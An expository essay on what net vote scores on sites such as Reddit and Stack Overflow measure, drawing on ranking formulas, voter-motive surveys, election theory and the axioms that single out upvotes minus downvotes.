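# What a Community Vote Score Measures: Approval, Agreement, Helpfulness and Truth

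## What a vote score is and what it might measure

A vote score is the number a website shows beside a post, comment or answer to summarize readers' votes on it. The most common form is net votes, or upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. Reddit, where people post links and text to topic forums called subreddits, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's technical questions, both use net votes. On both sites the score affects what visitors see first, and the votes also count towards a running total for the author, called karma on Reddit and reputation on Stack Overflow.

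A high score can reflect several kinds of quality. People may have voted for an answer because it was right, solved a problem, made them laugh or took their side in a quarrel, and readers can't tell which from the total.

### From a click to a score

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes Reddit's rules. A registered user may vote once on any item, up or down. Reddit ranks each comment only against other replies to the same parent, so a reply appears beneath its parent even if it has a higher score. A vote doesn't record the voter's reason or how strongly they feel. Someone who finds a comment accurate but rude has to combine both judgements into one vote or not vote at all.

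A reader who doesn't vote on a post leaves its score unchanged. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, pointed out that this wastes information, because many people who find something mediocre don't rate it, and suggested that some lists should use positive ratings per page view. Without a count of views, we can't tell whether people saw a post and were indifferent or never saw it. Richard Mills examined Reddit's voting records for March 2009 in a working paper on how the site functions. In the largest subreddit, about 104,500 of 150,000 posts never got a vote beyond the one that Reddit adds automatically. Mills thought it more likely that nobody had seen many of these posts than that readers had seen them and been indifferent.

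Stack Overflow restricts voting more. Upvoting requires 15 points of reputation and downvoting requires 125, although newer users now get "free votes" before they reach those thresholds (Stack Overflow, 2025). Since reputation comes mostly from other people's votes, earlier voters have in effect chosen who may downvote. Users also lose a point of reputation when they downvote an answer. Stack Overflow's *Optimizing for pearls not sand* (2011) records the end of the same penalty for questions. Reddit has no such penalty, and *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, mentions that some subreddits disable downvotes, so scores there count only upvotes. A score of 10 can therefore come from voters who could downvote without penalty, who would have lost reputation for downvoting, or who could not downvote at all.

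Sites then use the score to rank posts. Stack Overflow lists answers in descending order of score, and Stack Exchange, the network it belongs to, labels "Highest score" as the default in its sorting menu. Reddit's front page needs a regular turnover of posts, so its ranking also takes age into account. The "hot" formula that Mills described around 2012 combines a post's net score with its time of submission. It uses the base-10 logarithm of the score, so early votes count most, and going from 10 to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Newer posts get a higher time value, so when two posts have equal scores, the newer one ranks higher. Posts that rank higher get more readers, who cast more votes.

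Votes also affect the author. Joel Spolsky, who co-founded Stack Overflow, explained in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018) that an upvote moves a useful answer up the page and shows the writer that it helped someone. An upvote on an answer earns the writer 10 points, while a downvote takes away 2. The company sets these rates and has changed them. Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) announced that an upvote on a question would be worth 10 points instead of 5. The company applied the new rate to every past vote and expected about 2.4 million people to gain reputation as a result.

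A single upvote can raise a newcomer's reputation considerably. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow. The median asker in their sample had 15 points, so one upvote raised that person's reputation by 67 per cent. Reddit's karma is tied even more loosely to votes. Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained* quotes Reddit's help pages, which describe karma as "only an approximate reflection of your upvotes".

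### What subtraction discards

A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 10, and so does a comment with 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Everyone who voted on the first comment approved of it, while nearly half of those who voted on the second objected.

A little algebra shows where the difference went. Let n be the number of votes cast and p the approval ratio, which is upvotes divided by all votes. Then

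net votes = n × (2p − 1)

For the quiet comment this is 10 × 1, and for the disputed one it is roughly 210 × 0.048. A score can rise because a larger share of voters approves or because more people vote while a majority approves, and the product alone doesn't show which. Mills observed that Reddit's hot formula ranks a post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes the same as a post with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, if both were posted at the same time. Reddit had a "controversial" tab for posts with similar numbers of upvotes and downvotes, but Glenski and Weninger report that the site stopped showing the separate totals in July 2014.

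Sorting by the approval ratio has its own trouble. Miller's example is an item with 2 positive ratings and no negative ones, which beats an item with 100 positive and 1 negative. Two votes are hardly evidence of anything. Miller's remedy was to treat the votes as a sample and ask what the true share of approval is at least likely to be. The answer is the lower end of a confidence interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

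(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With few votes, the interval is wide and its lower end is well below p. As votes accumulate, the lower end approaches p. Reddit adopted this method for sorting comments and called it "Best". The post *New best comment sorting system*, on the forum LessWrong, compares the method to an opinion poll, with the votes so far as a sample of those the comment would get if everybody saw it.

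Codidact, a family of question-and-answer sites, uses a simpler correction. At its default setting, the formula in Codidact's *Answer scoring and ordering* is equivalent to adding two imaginary upvotes and two imaginary downvotes to every answer, then dividing upvotes by total votes. An answer with 7 upvotes and no downvotes scores 0.82 and ranks above an answer with 9 upvotes and 2 downvotes, which scores 0.73, although both have a net vote of 7.

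| Measure | 10 up, 0 down | 110 up, 100 down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net votes | 10 | 10 |
| Votes cast | 10 | 210 |
| Approval ratio | 100% | 52% |
| Wilson lower bound (95%) | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Ratio with two imaginary votes each way | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Author's reputation, at 10 points per upvote and −2 per downvote | 100 | 900 |

The disputed answer earns its author nine times as much reputation as the quiet one, even though both have the same score. This comparison, from the bottom row, does not account for any limit on daily gains.

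Stack Overflow considered Reddit's method but kept sorting by net votes. Its *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) gives mostly practical reasons: few questions attract more than 30 answers, the site has fewer votes to work with, and downvotes are probably much rarer because casting one carries a penalty. Another concern was that readers would be confused to see a lower score above a higher one. Miller calls sorting by net votes simply wrong, which seems too strong. It is wrong for estimating what share of voters approve, but it suits someone who wants to know how many more people a thing pleased than displeased.

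In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) tested which vote measure best matches how people feel about the votes they receive. They asked 66 paid online workers to imagine receiving 0 to 20 upvotes and 0 to 20 downvotes on a comment of their own, and to rate how they would feel on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of votes and calculated how much of the variation each measure explained. The approval ratio explained 92 per cent, net votes 88 per cent and the number of upvotes alone 41 per cent.

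The ratio did only slightly better, and the test covered only vote counts far below 110 against 100. The workers were also imagining how an author would feel, not judging whether the comment was good. In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues showed other workers the text of 171 real comments from news sites, without the authors' names, and had ten people label each one "good" (worth reading, or a contribution to the discussion) or "bad". The approval ratio that the comments had received on the sites explained only 12 per cent of the variation in these labels. The researchers took this as a sign that something about the community, besides the text, affects the votes. Some of the gap may also come from the labellers, who were outsiders reading each comment without its thread.

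### Six standards a score might reflect

A standard here is the test a contribution must pass to deserve a high score. Suppose a beginner asks why a Python program crashes with a "division by zero" error when it averages an empty list, and how to prevent the crash. Each reply below meets one standard and fails another.

| Standard | The test | A reply that passes | What it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
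| Correctness | What the reply claims is true | "Your program is dividing by zero." | Helpfulness: the asker knew that |
| Helpfulness | It serves the reader's purpose | "Python can't add up an empty list, so check that yours has something in it first." | Correctness: the check works, but Python adds up an empty list without complaint and gets 0 |
| Liking | The voter enjoys it | "Python crashes when it can tell you're nervous." | Correctness |
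| Agreement | The voter shares the view it expresses | "Nobody should be writing this in Python anyway." | Helpfulness |
| Conformity to community norms | It is the kind of contribution the group expects | A courteous, neatly formatted reply with sample code that still crashes | Helpfulness |
| Deserving more readers | Other people ought to see it | "Off topic, but thieves have taken over a package you're using and it now steals passwords." | Norms, on a site where replies must stick to the question |

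Correctness is the only one of the six that doesn't depend on who is reading or voting. Helpfulness varies with the reader, since an explanation that helps a beginner may be worthless to an expert. Voters find it hard to tell agreement from correctness in their own judgments, because anyone who holds a view thinks it is true, and the two differ only when the voter is mistaken. Agreement and liking are easier to tell apart. People can enjoy a joke that expresses no view, and they can find a comment tedious even when they share its opinion.

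The standards also overlap in practice, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing. On a programming site, a false answer is usually unhelpful, and the group's norms may demand accuracy. Spolsky says that upvotes bring the most useful answers to the top, downvotes show other people that an answer was wrong, and votes in general express the community's norms about good and bad. *What Is Reddit?* combines two standards when it explains an upvote as a sign that the user likes the content or at least thinks it is worth showing to other users.

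Correctness barely applies to some contributions. In February 2026, Stack Overflow began letting all users ask open-ended questions, after long being a place for the "single right answer" (Stack Overflow, 2026). A vote on a recommendation based on experience can hardly be a judgment of whether it is true.

### Four questions in one

Asking what a score encodes raises at least four questions: what the site's operators want voters to judge, what voters actually judge, what the sum of their votes represents, and what a reader can infer from it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

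Site operators publish how they want people to vote. Codidact, for example, tells its users to reward content that is clear, interesting, well-supported and correct, and not to vote based on personal preference. Such instructions can't establish whether voters follow them.

Even if everyone followed the voting guidelines, the score could be interpreted in more than one way. If everyone on a site voted only on correctness, a score of 10 would mean that ten more voters thought the comment true than thought it false. The score would not measure how true or important the comment is, and an obvious remark read by thousands would outscore an equally true but difficult one read by a dozen. One can also read the same votes as a count of satisfied people, or as a sample for predicting what the next person will think. Miller's later essay *Deriving the Reddit Formula* uses them for prediction, estimating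 from upvotes and downvotes the probability that a reader will like a story.

What a reader can infer from a vote score depends partly on knowing how votes usually fall on the site. Cheng and colleagues found that, among comments with at least ten votes, the bottom quarter on the political news site Breitbart included comments with approval ratios as high as 96 per cent. On CNN's site, the limit was 73 per cent. A comment with 90 per cent approval would therefore fall in the bottom quarter on Breitbart but well above it on CNN.

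On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. If that answer scores above 10 and another answer scores more than twice as much, the writer of the other answer earns the Populist badge. Twenty-one people earned it in February 2026. The company says the higher-scoring answer sometimes shows an alternative approach and sometimes replaces an outdated solution. If the accepted answer has a score of 12 and the other has 30, a reader can't tell from the scores whether the accepted answer still works.

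## What voters mean by a vote

### What sites ask their users to do

On its etiquette page, Reddit asks users not to downvote an acceptable post just because they dislike it. The rule applies only to downvotes. Suppose 100 people read a political comment and all follow the rule. If the 40 who agree with the comment upvote it and the other 60 don't vote, its score is 40. A comment taking the opposite side, which the other 60 support, would score 60. When users follow the rule, an unpopular comment avoids a negative score, but how high it scores still depends on how many readers agree with it. Pew Research Center, which has studied Reddit, defines the two arrows as ways for users to indicate their opinion of what they have read.

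Hacker News, a forum for technology links and discussion that the investor Paul Graham launched in 2007, is more permissive. In a thread titled *The default form of disagreement*, a user asked whether downvoting had become the default way to disagree. Graham, posting as pg, replied that people had always used downvotes for that. One objection in the thread was that if people get punished for unpopular opinions, fewer of them will express any. On another occasion, Graham told users that it was fine to vote up or down based on agreement.

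Stack Overflow wants votes to be about usefulness. *Why vote?*, a help page on the company's Teams site, defines an upvote as a signal that a post is interesting, well-researched and useful, and a downvote as a signal that it contains wrong information, is poorly researched or fails to communicate. Only the downvote definition mentions accuracy, so a user could follow the wording exactly and upvote a useful, well-researched answer that contains a mistake. The company still expects voting to send incorrect content to the bottom, and it also recommends upvoting to thank an author for their time and effort.

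*Why is voting important?*, the advice for Stack Internal, the company's in-house version of the product, also recommends upvoting posts that show research effort and are useful and clear. Research effort is a reason to reward the author, but it doesn't guarantee that the reader will learn anything. Codidact's *Voting* asks for upvotes on posts that add to the community and downvotes on those that detract from it, and notes that many posts do neither.

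These instructions don't always match the reasons a site gives for having votes. Stack Overflow's *The Value of Downvoting, or, How Hacker News Gets It Wrong* (2009) defended downvotes partly as a way for peers to express "disapproval or disagreement", a much broader use than pointing out wrong information. Its main argument was that without downvotes, a score of zero could mean that a post was bad, incorrect, uninteresting or mediocre. Users seldom downvoted, though. By March 2009 they had cast 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes, about ten to one.

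### One click, several acts

A vote can be a judgement that a contribution meets some standard, a reward for the author, an expression of the voter's feelings, or a request that other people see the contribution. A change in circumstances can affect these votes differently. Someone who wants to reward the author has little reason to vote once the author has closed their account. Someone who wants other people to see the contribution has little reason to vote once it is at the top of the page, while someone expressing their feelings doesn't much care where it ranks. Someone judging the contribution would vote the same way in all these cases.

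Jon Skeet, a programmer and prominent Stack Overflow user, wrote in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* (2009) that a vote is meant for both the author and the people who read the total. He generally upvotes an answer if he thinks it is both correct and helpful. He downvotes only what he finds actively unhelpful, usually because it is technically wrong or suggests something he considers a really bad idea, and he nearly always leaves a comment so that the author can fix it. He doesn't downvote an answer for being less helpful than the one above it. When he receives a downvote himself, he worries that he may have got something wrong and hardly cares about the lost points.

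Some of the programmers who replied to Skeet had met voters with different aims. One described people who post the same solution as someone else a minute later, downvote the earlier answer so that their own sits above it, and withdraw the downvote once the asker has accepted theirs. They downvote the answer only to lower its rank, not because they disagree with it. Another programmer was annoyed by people who upvote wrong answers to specialist questions because the answers look right. Those people are judging the answers, but they don't know enough to judge them well.

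A commenter in *Positivist's guide to voting*, a discussion on LessWrong, treated every vote as a preference about ranking and thought explanations belonged in replies. On that view, downvoting a correct comment isn't necessarily a mistake, since the voter may only think it is too high on the page.

Other voters have a particular total in mind. Graham noticed that users seem not to downvote a comment they disagree with if its score is already low enough. One of Skeet's readers rarely upvotes an answer that already has more than 20 votes and more than three times as many as the next-highest answer. Skeet also mentions "sympathy" upvotes from people who don't think an answer is good but don't think it deserves the negative score it has. Suppose 50 people disagree with a comment and each thinks −4 is low enough. The first four downvote it, the other 46 leave it alone, and the final score is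 the same as if only four people had disagreed.

Some people defend using votes to vent. *Why reddit style voting is actually great*, by a moderator of the discussion forum The Motte, argues that most people treat the arrows as like and dislike buttons, and that votes accurately convey those feelings to authors, who may not welcome them. The moderator would rather get a downvote than a short reply that expresses only dislike. Stack Overflow made a similar point in 2009, warning that people who can't downvote quietly are more likely to post a snarky reply.

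Downvotes can accurately record dislike and still be useless to the person who wrote the post. One person who replied to the moderator had answered a question on Reddit about which strategy a particular trader was using. By this person's account, the answer repeated the trader almost word for word, yet it got many downvotes and no corrections. The person learned that people disliked the answer but could not tell why.

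### Would you upvote a view you share?

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked Reddit users how likely they would be to upvote particular political views. The spiral of silence is the theory that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet. This makes their view look rarer than it is, which leads more of them to keep quiet.

The researchers used GPT-4, an AI model, to write pairs of opposing viewpoints on controversial topics, and active members of two large subreddits checked that the topics were relevant. The survey used 11 topics, including abortion rights, affirmative action and military spending. Participants named up to three political subreddits in which they were active and chose topics that suited each one. For each topic, they picked the viewpoint they agreed with, rated how strongly they agreed, and estimated how much most members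 of the subreddit would agree. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to upvote someone else's comment expressing the viewpoint.

Participants agreed with every viewpoint they rated, and a rating above 4 meant they were likely to upvote it. They were likely to upvote 83.0 per cent of the viewpoints they thought the majority shared, and 65.4 per cent of those they thought the majority didn't share. The two groups of viewpoints differ only in what participants believed about everybody else's views.

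If an upvote meant only "I agree", other people's opinions shouldn't matter. Zhao and colleagues found only weak evidence that they do. The average rating was 5.63 for views that participants thought popular and 4.93 for the others, but this gap of 0.70 shrank to 0.22 once the researchers adjusted for how strongly people agreed and for other differences between participants and between subreddits. The remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Strength of agreement was more clearly related to ratings, with an increase of one standard deviation going with a rating almost half a point higher (p < 0.001).

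The survey gives decent evidence that people are more willing to upvote what they strongly agree with, but only weak evidence that they hold back an upvote because they feel outnumbered. Participants were likely to upvote 53.3 per cent of the minority views they were unwilling to post themselves.

The final sample was only 439 responses from 58 people in the United States, covering 12 subreddits. The researchers had not planned the analysis of upvotes in advance, and the votes were hypothetical. The biggest gap, for the question of what a vote means, is that nobody rated a view they opposed. The viewpoints were also presented without supporting arguments. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the same people would upvote a careful comment from the other side, or refuse to upvote a sloppy one from their own.

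### Preferences and judgements

Political theorists have long disagreed about what an election vote should express. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, a philosophy dissertation, argues that people must interpret the act of voting before they can praise or criticize democracy, and that this interpretation is separate from how people actually vote and how they should. In *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit (1990) considered only two ideals plausible.

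Under what Brennan and Pettit call the preference ideal, a vote should show how the voter ranks the options by everything they care about, including private interests. It is the choice the voter would make if they could decide the election alone. Under the judgement ideal, a vote should show how the voter ranks the options by what is best for everyone, with no extra weight for the voter or the voter's friends. Brennan and Pettit quote John Stuart Mill, who held that a vote has no more to do with the voter's wishes "than the verdict of a juryman".

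Two voters with different preferences can both be right about what they want, and have nothing to argue about. But if they make different judgements about the public good, each has to think the other is mistaken.

Some economists deny that there are two ideals here. They argue that anyone who sincerely judges A better than B will be disposed to choose A, and that this disposition is a preference, so a vote for one's judgement is also a vote for one's preference. Brennan and Pettit reply that a judgement about the common good covers only certain considerations. A person can believe that a tax would be best for the country and, all things considered, still not want to pay it. Similarly, a reader can judge that a comment would be useful to most people in a thread and still want it to rank low because it makes the reader's side look foolish.

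Stack Overflow and Codidact ask for judgements of this limited kind, while Graham was content for people to vote their preferences. Some voters on The Motte apparently try to make such judgements without being told to. One wrote that they upvote posts they disagree with because they like having diverse views on the forum.

Brennan and Pettit don't expect voters in a large election to vote reliably even for the outcome they want. They imagine a middle-class American in 1988 who would be $12,000 better off under George Bush than under Michael Dukakis, and who has a 1 in 12,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. That voter's expected gain from voting for Bush is $12,000 × 1/12,000, or one dollar. If the voter's friends admire concern for the poor, being able to say honestly "I voted for Dukakis" is probably worth more than a dollar. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) describes this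 kind of reasoning as the main conclusion of the "expressive" account of voting, and contrasts elections with markets, where a person's choice usually does decide what they get.

On a website, a vote needs to be decisive for some purposes but not for others. An upvote on Stack Overflow normally adds to the author's reputation however many other people vote, so someone can reward the author without casting a decisive vote. Changing the order of the page is harder, because one vote can break a tie between two answers but can't reorder two answers with scores of 3 and 30. In a Reddit thread with thousands of voters, a voter probably gets more out of the act of voting than out of any change in the ranking.

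Their remedy for elections was to make votes less secret, because people who may have to defend a vote have a reason to cast one that others could accept. A few comment systems have tried something similar. In another reply on The Motte, a user recalled that Disqus, which supplies comment sections to other websites, showed who had upvoted a comment and, at one time, who had downvoted it. The user thought this discouraged people from downvoting everything posted by someone they disliked, because that person could see who was doing it.

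Open votes could also make people more timid. Zhao and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to post each viewpoint from their main account, and the average was 4.15 for views they thought popular and 3.01 for views they thought unpopular. That gap of 1.14 is larger than the 0.70 gap for upvotes, which are anonymous. Posting also takes more work than upvoting, so anonymity may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the researchers' expectation that people defer less to the majority when nobody can see them. Brennan and Pettit assumed a varied audience, which a political subreddit may not have.

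### When voters apply different standards

Trouble can arise if some people vote their preferences and others vote their judgements. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave an example in 1994, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* retells. Option A is in the interest of 40 per cent of voters and option B is in the interest of the other 60 per cent. Of all the voters, 80 per cent believe that B serves the common good and 20 per cent believe that A does, and these beliefs have nothing to do with anyone's interests. Now let the people who would gain from A vote for their interest, and let the people who would gain from B vote for the common good as they see it. A gets all of the first group and a fifth of the second:

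40% + (20% × 60%) = 52%

A wins, although it is against the interest of most voters and most voters believe it is worse for the community.

Suppose 100 people read a comment and vote on it. Forty share its view and 60 don't. In each group, 20 per cent think its facts are accurate and 80 per cent think they aren't. Someone who votes on agreement upvotes the comment if they share its view and downvotes it if they don't, while someone who votes on accuracy ignores the view.

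| How people vote | Up | Down | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on agreement | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Everyone on accuracy | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| Those who share the view on agreement, the rest on accuracy | 52 | 48 | +4 |
| Those who share the view on accuracy, the rest on agreement | 8 | 92 | −84 |
| Half of each group on agreement, half on accuracy | 30 | 70 | −40 |

In the third row the comment has a positive score, even though most readers disagree with it and most think it is inaccurate.

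The last row shows that mixing the standards isn't enough to cause this. Let a be the share of readers who agree with the comment, c the share who think it accurate, and g the share who vote on agreement. If g is the same on both sides, then

share of upvotes = g × a + (1 − g) × c

which always lies between a and c. The result can fall outside that range only when people on one side are more likely to vote on agreement than people on the other.

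With these numbers, the score is positive only if the two sides differ greatly in what they vote on. If all 60 opponents vote on accuracy, at least 38 of the 40 supporters must vote on agreement to push the score above zero. If all 40 supporters vote on agreement, the score falls to zero when just ten opponents do the same. The example also assumes that people's opinions of the facts are unrelated to their politics, which is hard to believe. If the 20 people who think the comment accurate are all among the 40 who share its view, the third row becomes 40 upvotes and 60 downvotes, the same result as if everyone had voted on agreement.

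A complete reversal like Wolff's is therefore probably rare on real sites. But any difference between the two sides in how often they vote on agreement will distort the score at least slightly, and a reader who sees only the total can't correct for it.

### In defence of the mixed vote

Wolff's problem arises when different voters apply different standards. Skeet applies two standards together, upvoting answers that are correct and helpful. If everyone on a site did this, the problem wouldn't arise, because an upvote would mean that the voter thought the answer was both correct and helpful.

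People normally recommend things they think are both well made and correct. Someone who lends a friend a guide to picking mushrooms wants it to be clearly written and right about which ones are poisonous. Asking voters to ignore correctness and reward only good explanations would promote some claims that are well explained but wrong. A reader who upvotes only what is both well made and right isn't confused about what votes are for, and may be doing what other readers would want.

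The defence is much stronger on Stack Overflow than on a political subreddit, because voters can often check an answer about code by running the program. On a question about immigration, they have only their own opinion of which conclusions are right. A conscientious voter who upvotes only good comments with correct conclusions will therefore upvote good comments from only one side. That voter may refuse to upvote sloppy comments from their own side and never downvote an opponent, but still will not upvote an equally good comment from the other side.

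A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one when voters require both quality and agreement, because a comment can fail either test and readers may guess wrong about which. One contributor to The Motte thought an article questioning mainstream views on climate change made some good points, but after seeing its low score felt that something must be wrong with the reasoning or the evidence. The voters may only have disliked the conclusion. Some people who worry about this want separate buttons for quality and agreement.

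### Can anyone separate the motives afterwards?

Patterns across many votes may reveal something about voters' reasons, even when nobody has recorded those reasons. In *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (2025), Kendall and Matsusaka looked for such patterns in California's ballot propositions, in which citizens vote for or against a single law. They used opinion polls on 168 propositions from 1986 to 2020, in which 31,007 people said how they intended to vote.

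Their model gives each voter two reasons to favour an option. One is how close the option is to the voter's own ideological position. The other is its value to everybody. In symbols, the benefit to a voter from option k is

−(k − θ)² + w × V(k)

where k is also the option's place on a line from left to right and θ is the voter's own place. V(k) is the common-good value, which is either 0 or 1, and w is the weight that the voter gives it. Voters don't observe V directly. Each gets a signal about whether the proposition is better than the existing law for everybody, worse, or no different. Kendall and Matsusaka estimated that this signal is right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess among the three.

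The model estimates ideology from how different kinds of voters split on the same proposition. Even after accounting for ideology, some propositions do better or worse than expected with voters of every kind. The model treats this shared pattern as the effect of information about the common good. If voters had no useful information in common, the differences in their votes that ideology doesn't explain would look random.

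A landslide is still ambiguous, because voters may all have learned that a proposition was good for the state, or the existing law may have been so far to one side that nearly everybody preferred the alternative. To choose between these explanations, Kendall and Matsusaka assume that the midpoint between the proposition and the existing law is more often near the political centre than at an extreme. They reason that people who propose changing an extreme law are more likely to want to move it towards the middle than further out. If ideology rarely produces lopsided votes, a landslide is more likely to mean that voters learned the proposition was good for the state. Kendall and Matsusaka acknowledge that the data can't test assumptions of this kind.

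The researchers concluded that 74 per cent of voters (73 per cent in the detailed results) gave the common good significant weight, meaning that the estimated weight was statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was also fairly large. Removing the common good from the average voter's decision would have changed that voter's chance of supporting a proposition as much as moving them 63 per cent of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican. The finding held up when the researchers allowed members of the same party to receive similar signals and looked for other shared influences, such as emotional campaign messages.

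The 74 per cent is an indirect estimate. Each person in the polls answered only a few questions, so the model estimates weights for types of voter by age, education, income and race. The formula for the weight can only produce positive numbers, although a separate test did reject a model with no common-good part. The method also defines "common good" broadly. If every voter faced the same risk of flooding and voted for levees purely out of self-interest, the method would still count that as the common good, whereas Brennan and Pettit would call it a preference.

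A website could try the same approach, substituting a post's political slant for ideology and its general quality for the common good. It would first need a record of how the same people, or the same types of people, voted on many posts. Sites have such records but usually show the public only totals.

Abstention would be a bigger problem. Pollsters question everyone in the sample, and Kendall and Matsusaka consider it an advantage that their data don't depend on turnout, because shared changes in turnout could distort the weights. On Reddit, people vote on whatever they see and care about. A post may get many upvotes from both left and right because it was good, or because the people who would have disliked it never opened the thread.

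The running score also causes a problem if people copy the votes they can already see. Their votes will then move together for reasons unrelated to quality, and the model would wrongly treat the copying as shared information about the post. The assumption about landslides also looks doubtful on a partisan forum, where most posts may lean the same way as most of the voters, so slant alone can easily produce near-unanimous approval.

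A site could avoid some of these problems by showing randomly chosen posts to randomly chosen users, hiding the scores, and asking for a vote on every post. The results would be much more like the California polls, and researchers could probably use them to separate what divides the site's users from what appeals to all of them. They still couldn't tell whether a post was accurate or just appealing, because a joke that amused everybody, or a false belief shared by people on both sides, would look just like good information.

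## Net votes as a sum of approval

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' opinions. Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, analyse an election that works like Reddit's arrows. Each voter gives each candidate +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval or 0 for neither, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If v(i, c) is reader i's vote on comment c, and there are N readers, then

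score of c = v(1, c) + v(2, c) + … + v(N, c)

which is upvotes minus downvotes. An election needs only the winner, whereas a website uses the whole ranking and also shows readers the totals.

### Voting with three grades

In score voting, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, voters grade every candidate using a fixed set of numbers, and the candidate with the highest average wins. Net votes are score voting with three grades. Without downvotes, as in a subreddit that disables them, only two grades remain and the method becomes approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The economist Claude Hillinger's *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005) groups both methods under "utilitarian voting", along with scales that allow any number in an interval.

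Score voting uses an average and websites use a total, but the two rank items the same way if a blank counts as 0, because every total is divided by the same N. If blanks are left out, the average grade is (upvotes − downvotes) / (upvotes + downvotes), or 2p − 1, where p is the approval ratio, so sorting by that average gives the same order as sorting by approval ratio. The choice between net votes and the ratio therefore depends partly on whether a blank should count as a grade of 0.

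Changing the grades from 1, 0 and −1 to 2, 1 and 0 adds one point per voter to every candidate's total, so the ranking stays the same if people vote the same way. But the change can affect how they vote. Alcantud and Laruelle cite experiments during the 2012 French presidential election in which voters gave fewer disapproving grades on the scale with a negative grade.

### Does the downvote add anything?

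Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, compared approval voting with a version that also allows votes against, in elections with one winner and at least three candidates. He found that a voter whose vote could decide the result would prefer to have the option of voting against, and would never abstain on any candidate. Voting for one candidate and against another changes the gap between them by two points, and abstaining on either one halves that effect.

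If everybody reasons this way, anyone who doesn't upvote a candidate downvotes it. With U upvotes from N voters,

score = U − (N − U) = 2U − N

and the ranking is the same as if the downvote didn't exist. Felsenthal reached the same conclusion about the outcome. Among 100 such voters, a comment with 70 upvotes scores 40 and one with 55 scores 10, in the order that upvotes alone would give.

Real voters do abstain. Alcantud and Laruelle call Felsenthal's conclusion controversial and point to the French experiments, where people given a neutral option used it. They suggest some people would rather abstain than express a random or false opinion. On a website most readers abstain on most comments, so we can learn something from a downvote that we can't learn from a missing upvote. Felsenthal also allowed that people may simply get satisfaction from voting against something.

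### What the axioms require of a thread

In voting theory, an axiom is a property that someone might reasonably want a voting rule to have. Alcantud and Laruelle proved that only net votes satisfy all three of these axioms: faithfulness, consistency and compensation. Their framework also assumes anonymity, which means the result depends on how many people cast each kind of ballot, not on who they are. Sites that give some voters extra weight don't meet that assumption.

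The faithfulness condition, which is hard to object to, applies when only one reader has voted in a thread. It requires the comments that the reader upvoted to come first. If the reader upvoted none, the comments they did not vote on come first, and if they downvoted every comment, all the comments tie.

Consistency is about merging groups. If the morning's readers and the evening's readers each put the same comment on top, it should still be on top when the site adds their votes together. The approval ratio fails this test:

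| Readers | Comment A | Comment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 9 up, 1 down (90%) | 80 up, 20 down (80%) |
| Evening | 30 up, 70 down (30%) | 2 up, 8 down (20%) |
| Whole day | 39 up, 71 down (35%) | 82 up, 28 down (75%) |

A has a higher approval ratio than B in both the morning and the evening, but a lower one over the whole day. This happens because most of A's votes came from the harsher evening crowd, while most of B's came from the morning. Net votes can't produce such a reversal, since the day's score is the morning's score plus the evening's. In this example, B has the higher net score in both periods and over the whole day.

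Compensation requires all comments to tie if each has as many upvotes as downvotes. A comment with 200 of each ties with a comment that nobody has voted on. Of the three axioms, only this one makes a downvote cancel exactly one upvote. Alcantud and Laruelle show this with a rule that counts approvals double. Suppose six people vote, and one candidate gets 1 approval and 5 blanks while another gets 3 approvals and 3 disapprovals. The divisive candidate wins 3 to 2 under the double-counting rule but loses 1 to 0 on net votes. Stack Overflow's reputation points also weigh an upvote on an answer more heavily than a downvote.

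Compensation is the easiest of the three to dispute on a website. Stack Overflow, for instance, penalises users for downvoting answers, so a downvote there may express a stronger opinion than an upvote. If so, counting the two equally needs its own justification.

The proof adds and removes groups of voters who can't affect the result. For example, among four readers, comment A gets 1 upvote and 3 blanks, and comment B gets 2 upvotes and 2 downvotes.

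1. Double the electorate with four more readers who vote the same way. By consistency, the winner stays the same. A now has 2 upvotes and 6 blanks, and B has 4 upvotes and 4 downvotes.
2. Add six readers who between them give A 3 upvotes and 3 downvotes and leave B blank. Both comments are balanced in this group, so it produces a tie by compensation and can't change the winner. A now has 5 upvotes and 3 downvotes, and B still has 4 and 4, with 6 blanks each.
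3. Alcantud and Laruelle prove separately that only the totals matter, so we can suppose that the same six readers left both comments blank, and remove them. We can also suppose that three of the remaining eight downvoted both comments, and remove those three as well.
4. Five readers are left. All of them upvoted A and only four upvoted B. By faithfulness, A comes first for each reader, sometimes tied with B, so by consistency A wins.

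A began with the higher net score, 1 against 0, and the same steps work for any set of votes.

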